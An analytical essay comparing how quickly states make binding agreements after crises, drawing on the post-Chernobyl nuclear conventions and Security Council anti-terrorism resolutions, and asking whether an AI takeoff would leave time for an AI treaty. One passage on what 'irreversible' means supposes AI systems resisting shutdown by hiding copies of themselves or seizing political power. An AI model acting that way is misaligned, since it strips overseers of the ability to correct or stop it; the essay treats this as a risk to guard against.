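# How fast states can agree after a sudden crisis, and whether an AI takeoff would leave them time

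## The two lengths of time being compared

States usually take years to make a treaty, but after some sudden crises they have finished one in months or even weeks. This matters for artificial intelligence because some people who want international limits on the most capable AI systems doubt that governments will accept any until something alarming happens in public. If they are right, an agreement will be useful only if states can reach it and put it into practice after that event, while people can still control the technology.

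The response time runs from the shock until agreed measures take effect. The available interval runs from the same shock until people can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk. An agreement can help only if the response time is shorter than the available interval. The rules must also be adequate, and the states that matter must follow them.

The two lengths can affect each other. If a few governments quickly stop the most dangerous work while they negotiate, states will have more time to agree. But developers who expect a ban might hurry to finish before it applies to them, which would leave less time.

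### Shocks, warnings and the point of no return

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts at AI research to far exceeding people at almost everything. The definition starts from AI research because AI that can do this research can speed up the development of its successors. People disagree about how long a takeoff would last, and a shock could come before or during it.

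A *visible shock* is a public event, harmful or not, that makes governments see a danger as urgent. It could be an accident or a laboratory demonstration. A *warning shot* is a visible shock that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. Suppose an AI system breaks into the computers of a large port and closes it for a week. If governments concluded only that ports need better security, they would write rules about ports and learn little from the event about AI that escapes human control.

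Oliver Guest, who has studied possible AI agreements between the United States and China, coined the term *risk awareness moment* for the point after which concern among the relevant people is so high that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". The Bristol AI Safety Centre used the term in a report on whether such an agreement could come in time. A risk awareness moment need not coincide with a shock, because concern might build through expert testimony without any single event, and a frightening event might not change what politicians will accept. The Bristol report counts only the concern of officials and the technical experts around them, partly because researchers disagree about how far public opinion moves American policy and partly because there was little polling on AI risk in China.

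The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk. It may come before any catastrophe, and it may go unnoticed at the time. The Bristol AI Safety Centre points out that a particular agreement can become useless before then, while people can still reduce the risk in other ways.

### From the shock to working rules

The response time has many parts, and the date reported in headlines about a "deal" usually falls somewhere in the middle. Officials first have to recognise the danger: find out what happened, decide that it could happen again or get worse, and conclude that their own country cannot deal with it alone. They then open talks, which means settling who takes part and in what forum. Negotiators agree a text, and the participating states adopt it. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the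 formal act that settles a treaty's form and content. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), adoption normally takes the consent of every state that helped draw up the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption does not yet bind any state.

Signature comes next, but most treaties among many states let governments sign subject to ratification. A state that signs on those terms takes on no positive duties under the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). It must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The duty might still have some value for AI, because a government that had signed a ban on very large training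 runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) would struggle to defend rushing to complete one before the ban took effect.

A state that ratifies a treaty gives the other states its consent to be bound. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even after the national parliament votes for ratification, the government must deposit a formal document with the office that keeps the treaty. Ratification generally has no deadline. A state that never signed can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes only one step.

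Entry into force is the date on which a treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it. Drafters normally write the condition for this into the text, and their choice can greatly affect how long it takes. Among the examples in the United Nations handbook, the 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions and took effect on the day of the sixth, while the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications and then a wait of at least two months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state on a list, followed by 180 days, so each listed state can hold up the whole treaty. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. A low threshold would let the agreement take effect early, but perhaps without the states that have the most advanced AI. Requiring all of those states to ratify would let any one of them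 delay it.

A treaty may be in force with nobody checking compliance. The Bristol AI Safety Centre distinguishes between setting up a verification body and carrying out its first inspections, because inspectors need access and may need changes to the hardware. For example, if an agreement relied on chips that record large training runs, someone would have to confirm that manufacturers were making those chips and track where they went.

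The following timeline is invented. It shows how far apart the dates can lie.

| Date | Event | Time since the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January, year 1 | An AI system shuts down hospital networks in several countries | None |
| 7 February, year 1 | Governments accept that a repeat could be far worse, and open talks | 4 weeks |
| 10 June, year 1 | A conference adopts a treaty limiting large training runs | 5 months |
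| 1 July, year 1 | Forty-five states sign, subject to ratification | Under 6 months |
| 1 April, year 2 | The last required ratification arrives | Nearly 15 months |
| 31 May, year 2 | The treaty enters into force after a 60-day wait | Nearly 17 months |
| 30 November, year 2 | Inspectors complete their first checks of data centres | Nearly 23 months |

It would be true to say that the world agreed in five months, but working rules with inspection took almost twenty-three. Suppose that the point of no return falls eighteen months after the shock, on 10 July of year 2. By then the treaty would have been in force for less than six weeks, and no inspector would have completed a check, even though adoption came thirteen months earlier. Whether those six weeks help depends on how far states comply without inspection. A government that is itself afraid of the technology might comply at once, but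 one that suspects a rival of cheating might not.

States can shorten the sequence by applying a treaty provisionally, which means following it before it is formally in force. They can do this if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. In the example, provisional application from the day of signature would bring the legal duties forward by about eleven months. But under the United Nations convention's default rule, a state can end its provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. States can also overlap stages, for example by having a new inspectorate hire and train staff while parliaments are still debating ratification.

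### The legal forms and what each one needs

Under the Vienna rules, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "pact" or a "protocol" can be one. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a country with advanced AI can avoid these duties by not joining. States may also agree that signature alone will bind them. The United Nations handbook describes this as common between two countries and rare among many. A two-country AI agreement could in principle bind both on the day they signed it, if each government had the domestic authority to sign on those terms.

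"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law, and the difference affects how quickly the United States can make an agreement. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for the US Congress, uses the word for an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate approve. An *executive agreement* binds the United States internationally without that Senate vote. Its authority can come from an ordinary act of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements are routine, not just for emergencies, and commentators estimate that they make up more than 90 percent of American international agreements.

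The president's power to make agreements without a Senate vote still has limits. Mulligan explains that American courts have not settled which subjects require a Senate vote. It is also unclear whether they would uphold an agreement that a president made alone, against the wishes of Congress and with uncertain authority. Many agreements also need new legislation before American courts can enforce them. Limits on private AI companies could well be among these, so a president who avoided the Senate vote might still need Congress to pass a law.

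The United Nations Security Council can create obligations for states without ratification. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can find that a state has committed aggression, or that peace has been broken or is in danger, and then order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications. Every member state agreed when it joined to carry out the Council's decisions, and duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other international agreements.

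Such a decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it, a power called the *veto*. A permanent member with doubts can instead abstain and let a resolution pass, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block a measure aimed at itself. This is a serious obstacle for AI because the companies that build most of the leading systems are in the United States and China, which both hold a veto. The Council could act quickly only on measures that both countries at least tolerated.

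Where a suitable treaty already exists, states can amend it and may be able to use its institutions. They must usually ratify the amendment, and unless the treaty provides otherwise, it does not bind parties that reject it. The United Nations handbook describes a quicker procedure in some treaties, under which an amendment takes effect a set time after circulation if no party objects. Other treaties let a large majority bind everyone. An amendment to the United Nations Charter, for example, binds all members once two thirds of them have voted for it in the General Assembly and two thirds have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure until the treaty is in force, so if AI changed quickly while ratifications were still coming in, governments would need a further agreement to correct the first.

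A *political declaration* contains commitments but no legal duties, and leaders can issue one on the day they settle its wording. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on a definition of such texts. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) presented the version from the Commission's drafting committee, which describes a written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. A declaration may help lawyers interpret a treaty or have binding effects under a country's own law. It can also create moral and political pressure. A declaration may be enough when every government already wants to do what it has promised, but it offers much weaker assurance when a government could gain a strategic advantage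 by secretly breaking its word.

### What "irreversible" could mean

The end of the available interval is harder to date than its beginning, because people often describe it as the moment AI development becomes irreversible, and "irreversible" can mean several different events.

The time available for an agreement can run out when a model's *weights* escape. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that largely make up a trained AI system. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. If the developer publishes them, or a thief copies them and passes them on, governments have no practical way to recall every copy. It is then too late for an agreement to keep that model out of general use, but an agreement to stop anyone from training a more powerful model could still work.

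Research methods can spread without leaked files, because scientists publish, change employers and rediscover one another's results. Once many groups know how to build a dangerous system, it is too late to agree to keep the method secret. Limits on computing hardware may still work while the method needs many specialised chips. The Bristol AI Safety Centre concludes that chip controls would become irrelevant if efficiency gains removed that need. This could happen gradually, as the computing power required fell below the amount that inspectors could reliably find.

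If one actor gained a decisive lead, the interval for reaching agreement would close for political reasons. A state or company might get so far ahead that the others had nothing to offer it and no means of restraining it. This could happen even if its AI were fully under its control and every AI system in the world could still be shut down. Its leaders could still choose to be careful, but other governments would have lost the chance to negotiate limits with a party that needed their consent.

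People might also lose the ability to switch AI off, in either of two ways. AI systems might resist by hiding copies of themselves or taking political power; the Bristol report includes a rapid takeover among the events that would make an agreement useless. Or people might come to rely on AI so heavily for electricity, payments and defence that no government could accept the disruption of stopping it. The Bristol AI Safety Centre calls this irreversible entanglement. It could be far advanced before any AI system was capable of a takeover, and there might be no single day when it became obvious.

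An estimate of how much time states have is therefore of little use unless it specifies which event ends that time. Suppose a dangerous model's weights leak one year after a shock, and people lose the ability to switch AI off two years later. In the invented timeline, the treaty's first inspections take place after almost twenty-three months. That would be too late to contain the leaked model, but inspectors would still have about thirteen months to help stop the training of a more dangerous one.

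## Treaties in five months: the nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is probably the best-known case of a sudden crisis leading quickly to new treaties. Five months later, states adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. The first was in force six months after the explosion and the second after ten. But states had been working on much of the content for years, and neither convention required any government to run its reactors more safely.

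### From the explosion to the law

| Date | Event | Days since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Reactor 4 at Chernobyl explodes | 0 |
| 28 April | Workers at Forsmark in Sweden detect radiation; Moscow admits an accident | 2 |
| 21 May | The International Atomic Energy Agency's board calls a meeting of experts to draft two agreements | 25 |
| 21 July | The experts begin work | 86 |
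| 15 August | The experts agree on both texts | 111 |
| 26 September | States adopt both conventions and begin signing | 153 |
| 27 October | The notification convention enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force | 306 |

Sweden was the first foreign government to learn of the danger, when staff at its Forsmark nuclear plant measured abnormally high radiation two days after the explosion. Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure. Fallout spread across much of Europe, so many governments had a direct interest in a rule obliging their neighbours to warn them.

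The Soviet Union soon began to cooperate. By 10 May, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, it had agreed to supply daily radiation readings from seven weather stations, to explain the cause of the explosion at a conference in Vienna that summer, and to discuss a worldwide early warning system. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. The state responsible for the accident was asking for new rules within three weeks, so the negotiators never had to persuade it that a treaty was needed.

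They also had a place to meet, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This UN-linked organisation promotes peaceful nuclear energy and publishes safety standards, and both Cold War blocs were already members. Australia pressed for the two agreements in early May, and West Germany urged special sessions of the agency's board and of its General Conference, where all members sit. Experts from 62 states divided the work among three groups and agreed on both texts by consensus in under four weeks. The papers that went to the conference, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), include both drafts and a record of the experts' last meeting.

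Drafting took only about a sixth of the time between the explosion and adoption. Two months passed between the board's decision and the experts' first day, and another six weeks between their last day and adoption. The conference changed little. Mexico's delegate said at its closing meeting that the conventions had seemed satisfactory from the outset and that the hard bargaining had been over the political document that accompanied them, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Delegates adopted all the texts by acclamation, and fifty states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed at once.

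### What a state must do

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to warn others when an accident there releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could be "of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that the release may affect what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, its monitoring readings and the protective measures it has taken. It must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

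The notification convention covers reactors, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste sites, transport, radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. A Swiss expert considered it the first multilateral treaty to cover military nuclear facilities, so the negotiators got governments to agree to report accidents they might have preferred to keep secret.

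The convention's weak point is its test for when a state must report an accident. The government that has had the accident first judges whether the release could matter abroad, and the convention does not define "radiological safety significance". The Swiss expert warned that European governments had interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. The Netherlands wanted states to report, at least voluntarily, any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. That test would have been much clearer, because a government knows whether it has ordered an evacuation but may misjudge, in good faith, where the wind will carry a cloud.

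Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the late disclosure in April 1986 on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*. If that was true, Soviet officials could have stayed silent for just as long under the convention without knowingly breaking it. A treaty on reporting AI accidents would have the same flaw if it let each government decide whether an accident at one of its own companies could affect anyone else.

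The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, requires even less of a state that doesn't need help itself. Each party tells the IAEA which experts and equipment it could offer. A party that receives a request must answer promptly, but it may refuse, and it sets the terms of any help it gives. The country requesting help has heavier duties. Unless it opts out of these provisions when it joins, it must give foreign helpers immunity from arrest and tax, and pay for most claims over damage they cause.

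### What the negotiators left out

Neither convention sets a safety standard for reactors or gives anyone the right to inspect a plant. A state that fails to warn others faces no penalty. Another party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if a year of consultation fails, but any state may exempt itself from that procedure when it joins, and several did. The negotiators also left out compensation for countries harmed by fallout. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary.

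The hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons. India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a duty to report every accident with significant effects across a border, whatever its source. The United States objected on grounds of national security, and until the day before the experts' final meeting its representative had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The compromise was a short new article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The United States authorised its representative to accept this, and he told the meeting that it would be irresponsible not to take one more step towards a text that so many national leaders had asked for.

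The states with nuclear weapons answered the remaining objections with promises made outside the treaty. The American expert said his country would report all accidents that might have effects across a border, as a matter of national policy. The Soviet, British and Chinese experts made similar statements, and by the end of September all five nuclear-weapon states, including France, had pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. These pledges helped save the consensus. Spain had repeatedly said it would stay out unless the negotiators accepted its proposals, but it cited the nuclear-weapon states' statements as its reason for joining.

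Other states were less satisfied. The Indian expert pointed out that if weapons accidents were as unlikely as the weapon states claimed, those states would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to refuse a binding duty. France had favoured full coverage but thought that any state could withhold information that might endanger its national security, a view that would weaken even the compulsory part of the convention. India and all the other states that had wanted more still allowed the text to pass.

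### How much text already existed

Governments had been discussing nuclear accident agreements for more than twenty years before Chernobyl. Four Nordic countries and the IAEA signed a pact on emergency help in 1963. The agency also worked on a wider agreement in the mid-1960s, but its board came to see it as unattainable. In 1967 the agency circulated model texts that neighbouring countries could adapt.

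The next push followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped and no other country was harmed. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later asked the IAEA to arrange negotiations on a convention about nuclear accidents. According to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), governments accepted that a binding agreement would be useful but expected it to take a long time, so they chose to write advisory guidelines first, which could later serve as the basis for a treaty.

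The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union had helped write the reporting guidelines but did not report Chernobyl promptly. When a journalist asked Hans Blix, the agency's director general, what difference the new convention would have made, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

By the time the experts met in July 1986, IAEA staff had turned this material into working drafts of both treaties, which Australia's expert called invaluable. Chile's representative thought that the experts had made the texts more comprehensive. But Argentina complained that the convention did not reflect all the recommendations in the 1985 guidelines, particularly those on which events to report and on joint planning. It seems that states could quickly accept general duties, while the detail that would have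 made those duties more precise remained advisory.

The American expert said at the last meeting that his government had proposed a convention in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for one until the previous few months. By his account, Chernobyl created the political will to act on an existing proposal. Counting from Three Mile Island, states took about seven and a half years to agree on a binding duty to warn.

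### The three-state rule and the promises that filled the gap

Each convention was to enter into force thirty days after any three states, with or without reactors, had consented to it. Three states bound themselves to the notification convention by signature alone on the day it opened, so it took effect a month later.

The low threshold did not guarantee quick entry into force. The assistance convention had the same rule and opened for signature on the same day, but it entered into force four months after the notification convention, so its third consent must have come in late January. It probably took longer because many states needed new legislation before they could join, since the convention deals with immunities, taxes and legal claims. The Vienna Convention on liability for nuclear damage, adopted in 1963, needed only five ratifications but took fourteen years to get them. A low threshold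 saves time only when a few governments are ready to commit themselves at once.

It also shows little about who has accepted the duty. Argentina's expert called the small number "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention", and objected that a government could bind itself merely by failing to state that its signature was subject to ratification. On 27 October the convention bound only the few states that had fully consented. The United States, for instance, had signed but still needed the Senate's approval.

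States dealt with this gap in two ways. The convention lets a state declare that it will apply the text provisionally until it becomes a full party, and the chairman of the experts' meeting hoped that the conference would recommend this. Representatives of most countries with working nuclear power plants also promised in September to observe the notification agreement before it took effect, according to the Los Angeles Times. Japan could not yet sign because it first had to complete its domestic procedures, but it told the conference that it would promptly inform the IAEA and affected countries if it had such an accident.

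So within five months of the explosion, countries with much of the world's nuclear industry had made a political commitment to give warning of accidents, before any state had a legal duty to do so under the treaty. Governments could easily offer this because following the text early would burden them only if they had an accident, and even then the main harm would be embarrassment. A government would find it much harder to follow a treaty early if that meant stopping something it did every day.

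More states joined gradually. In August 1987, Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* listed 68 states that had signed or ratified the notification convention, including Luxembourg but not Argentina. Luxembourg had stayed out of the assistance convention, as it had warned it probably would, because that convention allowed a country that caused an accident to charge its victims for helping them. Today the notification convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

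Putting the conventions into operation took longer than making them law. In January 1989, almost three years after Chernobyl, the IAEA first published its manual for sending and handling notifications and requests for help. The national authorities responsible for sending warnings did not start meeting regularly until 2001. In 2005 the agency tested the arrangements with a simulated emergency at the Cernavoda plant in Romania.

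There is little evidence on how the duty has worked in real accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA noted that, by 2006, several events had fallen outside the strict scope of the two conventions. The IAEA had responded by building a round-the-clock emergency centre for radiation events of any cause, which suggests that the practical system has become broader than the legal duty. Evasion would be hard to prove, because a government that kept quiet could say it had not expected any significant effect abroad, and the convention gives nobody the power to check.

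### Where the same shock worked slowly, and a later one produced no treaty

Chernobyl was a failure of reactor safety, but a treaty on that subject took eight years. Governments had resisted binding standards since the 1960s because they saw a power station, which stays inside one country unlike a ship or an aircraft, as that country's own business. The IAEA updated its voluntary safety codes in 1988, but its members did not ask for an outline of a safety convention until September 1991, after a conference in Vienna.

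States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after the Chernobyl explosion. Negotiators had considered covering the whole nuclear fuel cycle and radioactive waste, but after long argument they limited the treaty to civil power plants on land. It requires each party to maintain a legal framework for nuclear safety and to act on matters such as staffing, funding, plant design and emergency planning. According to the preamble, these are general principles rather than detailed standards.

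Lawyers call the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention" because it relies on the parties' shared interest in safety rather than on penalties. Every three years each party reports on its own performance and the other parties review the report. The first review took place in 1999. IAEA lawyers, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, point to progress on safety and growing openness, and reject the pessimism of some observers who had expected little from the process. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. Achieving that wide membership took time and a fairly undemanding text, although the convention still covered more of how states run their nuclear industry than either of the 1986 agreements.

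States also moved slowly on compensation. The first liability treaty after Chernobyl, adopted in September 1988, only linked two existing compensation systems and did not cover the losses of 1986.

The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, and states again reacted quickly. Ten days after it began, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told the board that the emergency framework "reflects the realities of the 1980s, not of the 21st century". The Diplomatic Courier reported that in April, at a meeting that was already due, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed to review their plants and to hold a special session the following year. But the main result in 2011 was a non-binding action plan.

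The accidents themselves probably explain some of the difference. Early Japanese estimates put the release of radioactive material into the air at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, and no government had concealed a cloud that was drifting over its neighbours. The law had also changed. In 1986 states had no general duty to warn one another, and they could easily fill that gap with text they already had. By 2011 that duty existed, and the obvious next steps were compulsory standards and inspection. Those would have required governments to give up some control over their own power plants, and they accepted neither, even after a disaster with the highest severity rating.

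## Binding orders in days: the Security Council after 11 September 2001

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council took seventeen days to impose new duties on every UN member. The duties covered criminal law, banking and border control, and they became binding without any parliament's approval, although governments took much longer to carry them out. By comparison, the first nuclear accident convention became law six months after Chernobyl, and only for the few states that had consented to it.

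### Two days with the text

The UN Security Council first acted the day after the attacks. At its *4370th meeting* (2001), it passed Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks, declared them a threat to international peace and recognised the right of self-defence. The resolution did not require governments to change their laws.

The United States proposed a far more demanding text on Wednesday 26 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001), and the Council voted that Friday night. Members had discussed the draft in private but held no public debate before the vote. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), the meeting began at 9.55 p.m. and ended at 10 p.m. A United Nations press release, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), lists it as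 taking place almost an hour later and lasting three minutes. All fifteen members voted in favour, and none made a speech.

States outside the Council could not object in time. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, gives this and the strength of feeling after the attacks as the two reasons why there was no open protest against the resolution. Some governments did say the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, should have considered the matter. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, answered that there was a real threat "now, today".

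### What every state had to do

The provisions of Resolution 1373 in which the Council "decides" are binding. They required every state to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorism, to freeze the assets of people involved in terrorist acts "without delay", and to stop anyone on its territory from giving them money or financial services. States also had to deny terrorists safe haven, bring them to justice, help with other countries' investigations, and control their borders and identity papers. In the provisions that use "calls upon", the Council only asked states to exchange intelligence faster, to check that asylum seekers had not taken part in terrorism, and to join the existing treaties on terrorism.

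Part of Resolution 1373 came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. The General Assembly had adopted the convention in December 1999, but only four states had joined by September 2001 and it was not yet in force. Hinojosa-Martínez's *A Critical Assessment of the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 1373* traces the duty to criminalise terrorist financing to the convention's fourth article. Other clauses of the resolution go further than the convention. The convention provides for freezing money used or set aside for terrorist crimes, while the resolution covers all the assets of anyone who takes part in such crimes, of organisations they control and of people who act for them. The resolution's ban on financial services has no counterpart in the convention.

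The negotiators after Chernobyl had also started from existing text, but left out some of its more demanding recommendations. The Council's members did the opposite, probably because the burden seemed to fall on terrorists and their backers, whom no government wanted to defend.

Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism. Rosand (2003), in *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism*, explains that the sponsors wanted a text that would pass quickly. They did not want to repeat the argument over the definition that had already stalled work on a general terrorism treaty in the General Assembly's legal committee. The Council tried to supply a definition three years later, in Resolution 1566, but that definition did not win general acceptance. The officials who monitored Resolution 1373 mostly accepted whatever definition each country used.

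### Reports came quickly, working controls did not

The Council created a Counter-Terrorism Committee made up of all fifteen Council members and asked every state to report within 90 days on what it had done. The committee started with about ten experts. They read each report, and the committee replied in confidence, usually with questions and sometimes with suggestions for new laws.

Rosand found that only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had not reported eighteen months after the vote. Even Iraq and North Korea had reported. But a government could file a report without achieving much. For example, Saudi Arabia told the committee in August 2002 that no financial operations with terrorist aims had so far come to light in the country.

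Governments also joined treaties and changed their laws. Before the attacks, only Botswana and the United Kingdom had joined all twelve UN treaties and protocols on terrorism. By the spring of 2003, another 29 states had done so. The financing convention went from 4 parties to 182 by May 2013. Hinojosa-Martínez credits the committee with substantial improvements in most states' terrorism laws, although the work remained unfinished in some regions. Some of these governments would surely have acted after such an attack even without the resolution.

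The Council made the law in seventeen days, but many countries took more than a decade to carry it out fully. In 2011, ten years after the Council had ordered states to freeze terrorist assets without delay, the committee's own staff reported that "a vast majority of States" did not yet freeze funds as a preventive measure and instead relied on criminal proceedings to seize them. Most states also lacked the expertise to investigate and prosecute terrorist financing.

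The Council had few means of hurrying them. From 2004 the committee had a larger staff of around 40, who had visited 75 countries by the end of 2012, always with the government's consent. Some states grew uncomfortable as the committee's criticisms became more detailed, and in 2007 it stopped publishing states' reports. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that the Council set fixed penalties for states that did not comply. The Council ignored the advice, and as of 2013 it had not punished any state for breaking Resolution 1373.

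### The second attempt took seven months

On 23 September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Council for another such resolution, this one requiring all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and keep the materials secure. The Council passed Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, again unanimously.

| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | A proposal by the American president |
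| Time from that event to the vote | 17 days | 7 months |
| Open debate before the vote | None | 22 April 2004 |
| Key definitions | No definition of terrorism | Non-state actors, means of delivery and related materials |
| Time allowed for first reports | 90 days | 6 months |

According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States spent nearly three months drafting its proposal for Resolution 1540, three more persuading the other permanent members, and a final month winning over the rest of the Council. The stages probably overlapped, since *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) dates the first draft among the permanent members to October 2003. New versions sometimes followed every three or four days.

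Much of the bargaining was over what the United States might do with the text. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" shipments of weapons if necessary. China objected because it was wary of an American-led coalition that intercepted suspicious cargoes at sea, and it agreed only after the word was removed. Germany wanted a commitment to disarmament and got a mention in the preamble. Pakistan, whose scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just been exposed as the head of a nuclear smuggling network, secured wording to ensure that the resolution applied only to the future. The sponsors also made clear that the resolution would not bind a state to treaties it had not joined. The final text was more careful than Resolution 1373, though it still left each government to decide which controls were "appropriate" and "effective".

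This probably took so much longer for several reasons. The most important was probably that no terrorist had just used such a weapon, which gave governments time to raise their other objections. Pakistan argued that the threat was not imminent. The subject also involved states' own weapons programmes and exports. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq in 2003 on a disputed reading of an earlier resolution, so other governments examined anything that might seem to authorise force. And, as Musmeci points out, states had not expected the Council to legislate again after Resolution 1373.

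### May the Council make law for everyone?

The two resolutions started a legal dispute that continues today. Critics question whether the Council has the authority to make general law and whether doing so is wise. Ezra observes in the journal *International Law Studies* that writers often treat these as one question.

Paul Szasz argued in 2002 that the Council "broke new ground" with Resolution 1373. It had previously used its power to give orders to all states only when disciplining a particular country. The new orders named no country and had no end date. Musmeci reads Szasz as finding no law-making power for the Council in the UN Charter, but Szasz still welcomed the results because ordinary treaty-making had fallen behind urgent needs.

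Matthew Happold took a stricter view, calling the Council's role "essentially reactive". He argued that the Charter gives each UN body its own functions, and makes the General Assembly responsible for encouraging the development of international law. José Alvarez objected that the Council had bypassed the multilateral treaty, the usual means by which states express a common interest. The Council had acted before enough states had joined the financing convention for it to take effect, had gone beyond what the convention required, and had left states no choice of staying out.

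Stefan Talmon defended the Council in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), arguing that a general danger can count as a threat to the peace just as a particular crisis can, provided that the Council's orders have a genuine link to keeping the peace. Eric Rosand pointed out that the Charter's text does not confine the Council to particular situations. He thought reading in such a limit would leave the Council unable to deal with dangers that have no borders and no obvious end. Rosand still wanted safeguards, since 176 UN members had no vote on the Council. His argument from the Charter's silence has a weakness, because the Charter does not expressly give the Council power to legislate either.

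Governments were as divided as the lawyers. After voting for Resolution 1540 at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". India refused to accept duties drawn from treaties it had not signed. Switzerland, Algeria and the Philippines had similar doubts but were willing to accept the resolution as an exception. Egypt suggested that any such order should last only until states had concluded a treaty, which would have kept most of the speed while giving every state a say in the permanent rules.

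From 2014 to 2019 the Council passed four more resolutions of this kind, mainly about people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. More than a hundred states supported one of them, Resolution 2178. Musmeci concludes that states now accept law made by the Council, but only on terrorism. Wang (2025) is more sceptical. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* finds that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade because it learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540. Wang regards both earlier resolutions as binding, but thinks that political changes have made it impossible to expand the practice.

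A state that opposed a Council order on AI would therefore have a serious legal argument. But it could not challenge the vote directly in any court, so it would more likely comply slowly or grudgingly.

### What the hurry cost

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele describes the damage done when the Council ordered states to punish terrorism without defining it. Many states therefore wrote definitions that suited them. Brunei's includes a person who "counsels disobedience to the law or to any lawful order". Some governments took old laws against subversion or communism and replaced those words with "terrorism".

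For the tenth anniversary of the attacks, the Associated Press counted 119,000 arrests for terrorism offences since 2001 and more than 35,000 convictions, in 66 countries. More than half of the convictions were in Turkey and China, where the accused were mainly Kurdish separatists and Uighurs, whose conflicts with their governments had little to do with al-Qaeda. Both governments had been prosecuting these groups long before 2001, and the figures do not show how many people would have gone to prison without Resolution 1373. But the resolution gave both governments an international duty to cite, and Scheppele argues that many states treated it as permission or cover for measures they might not otherwise have taken.

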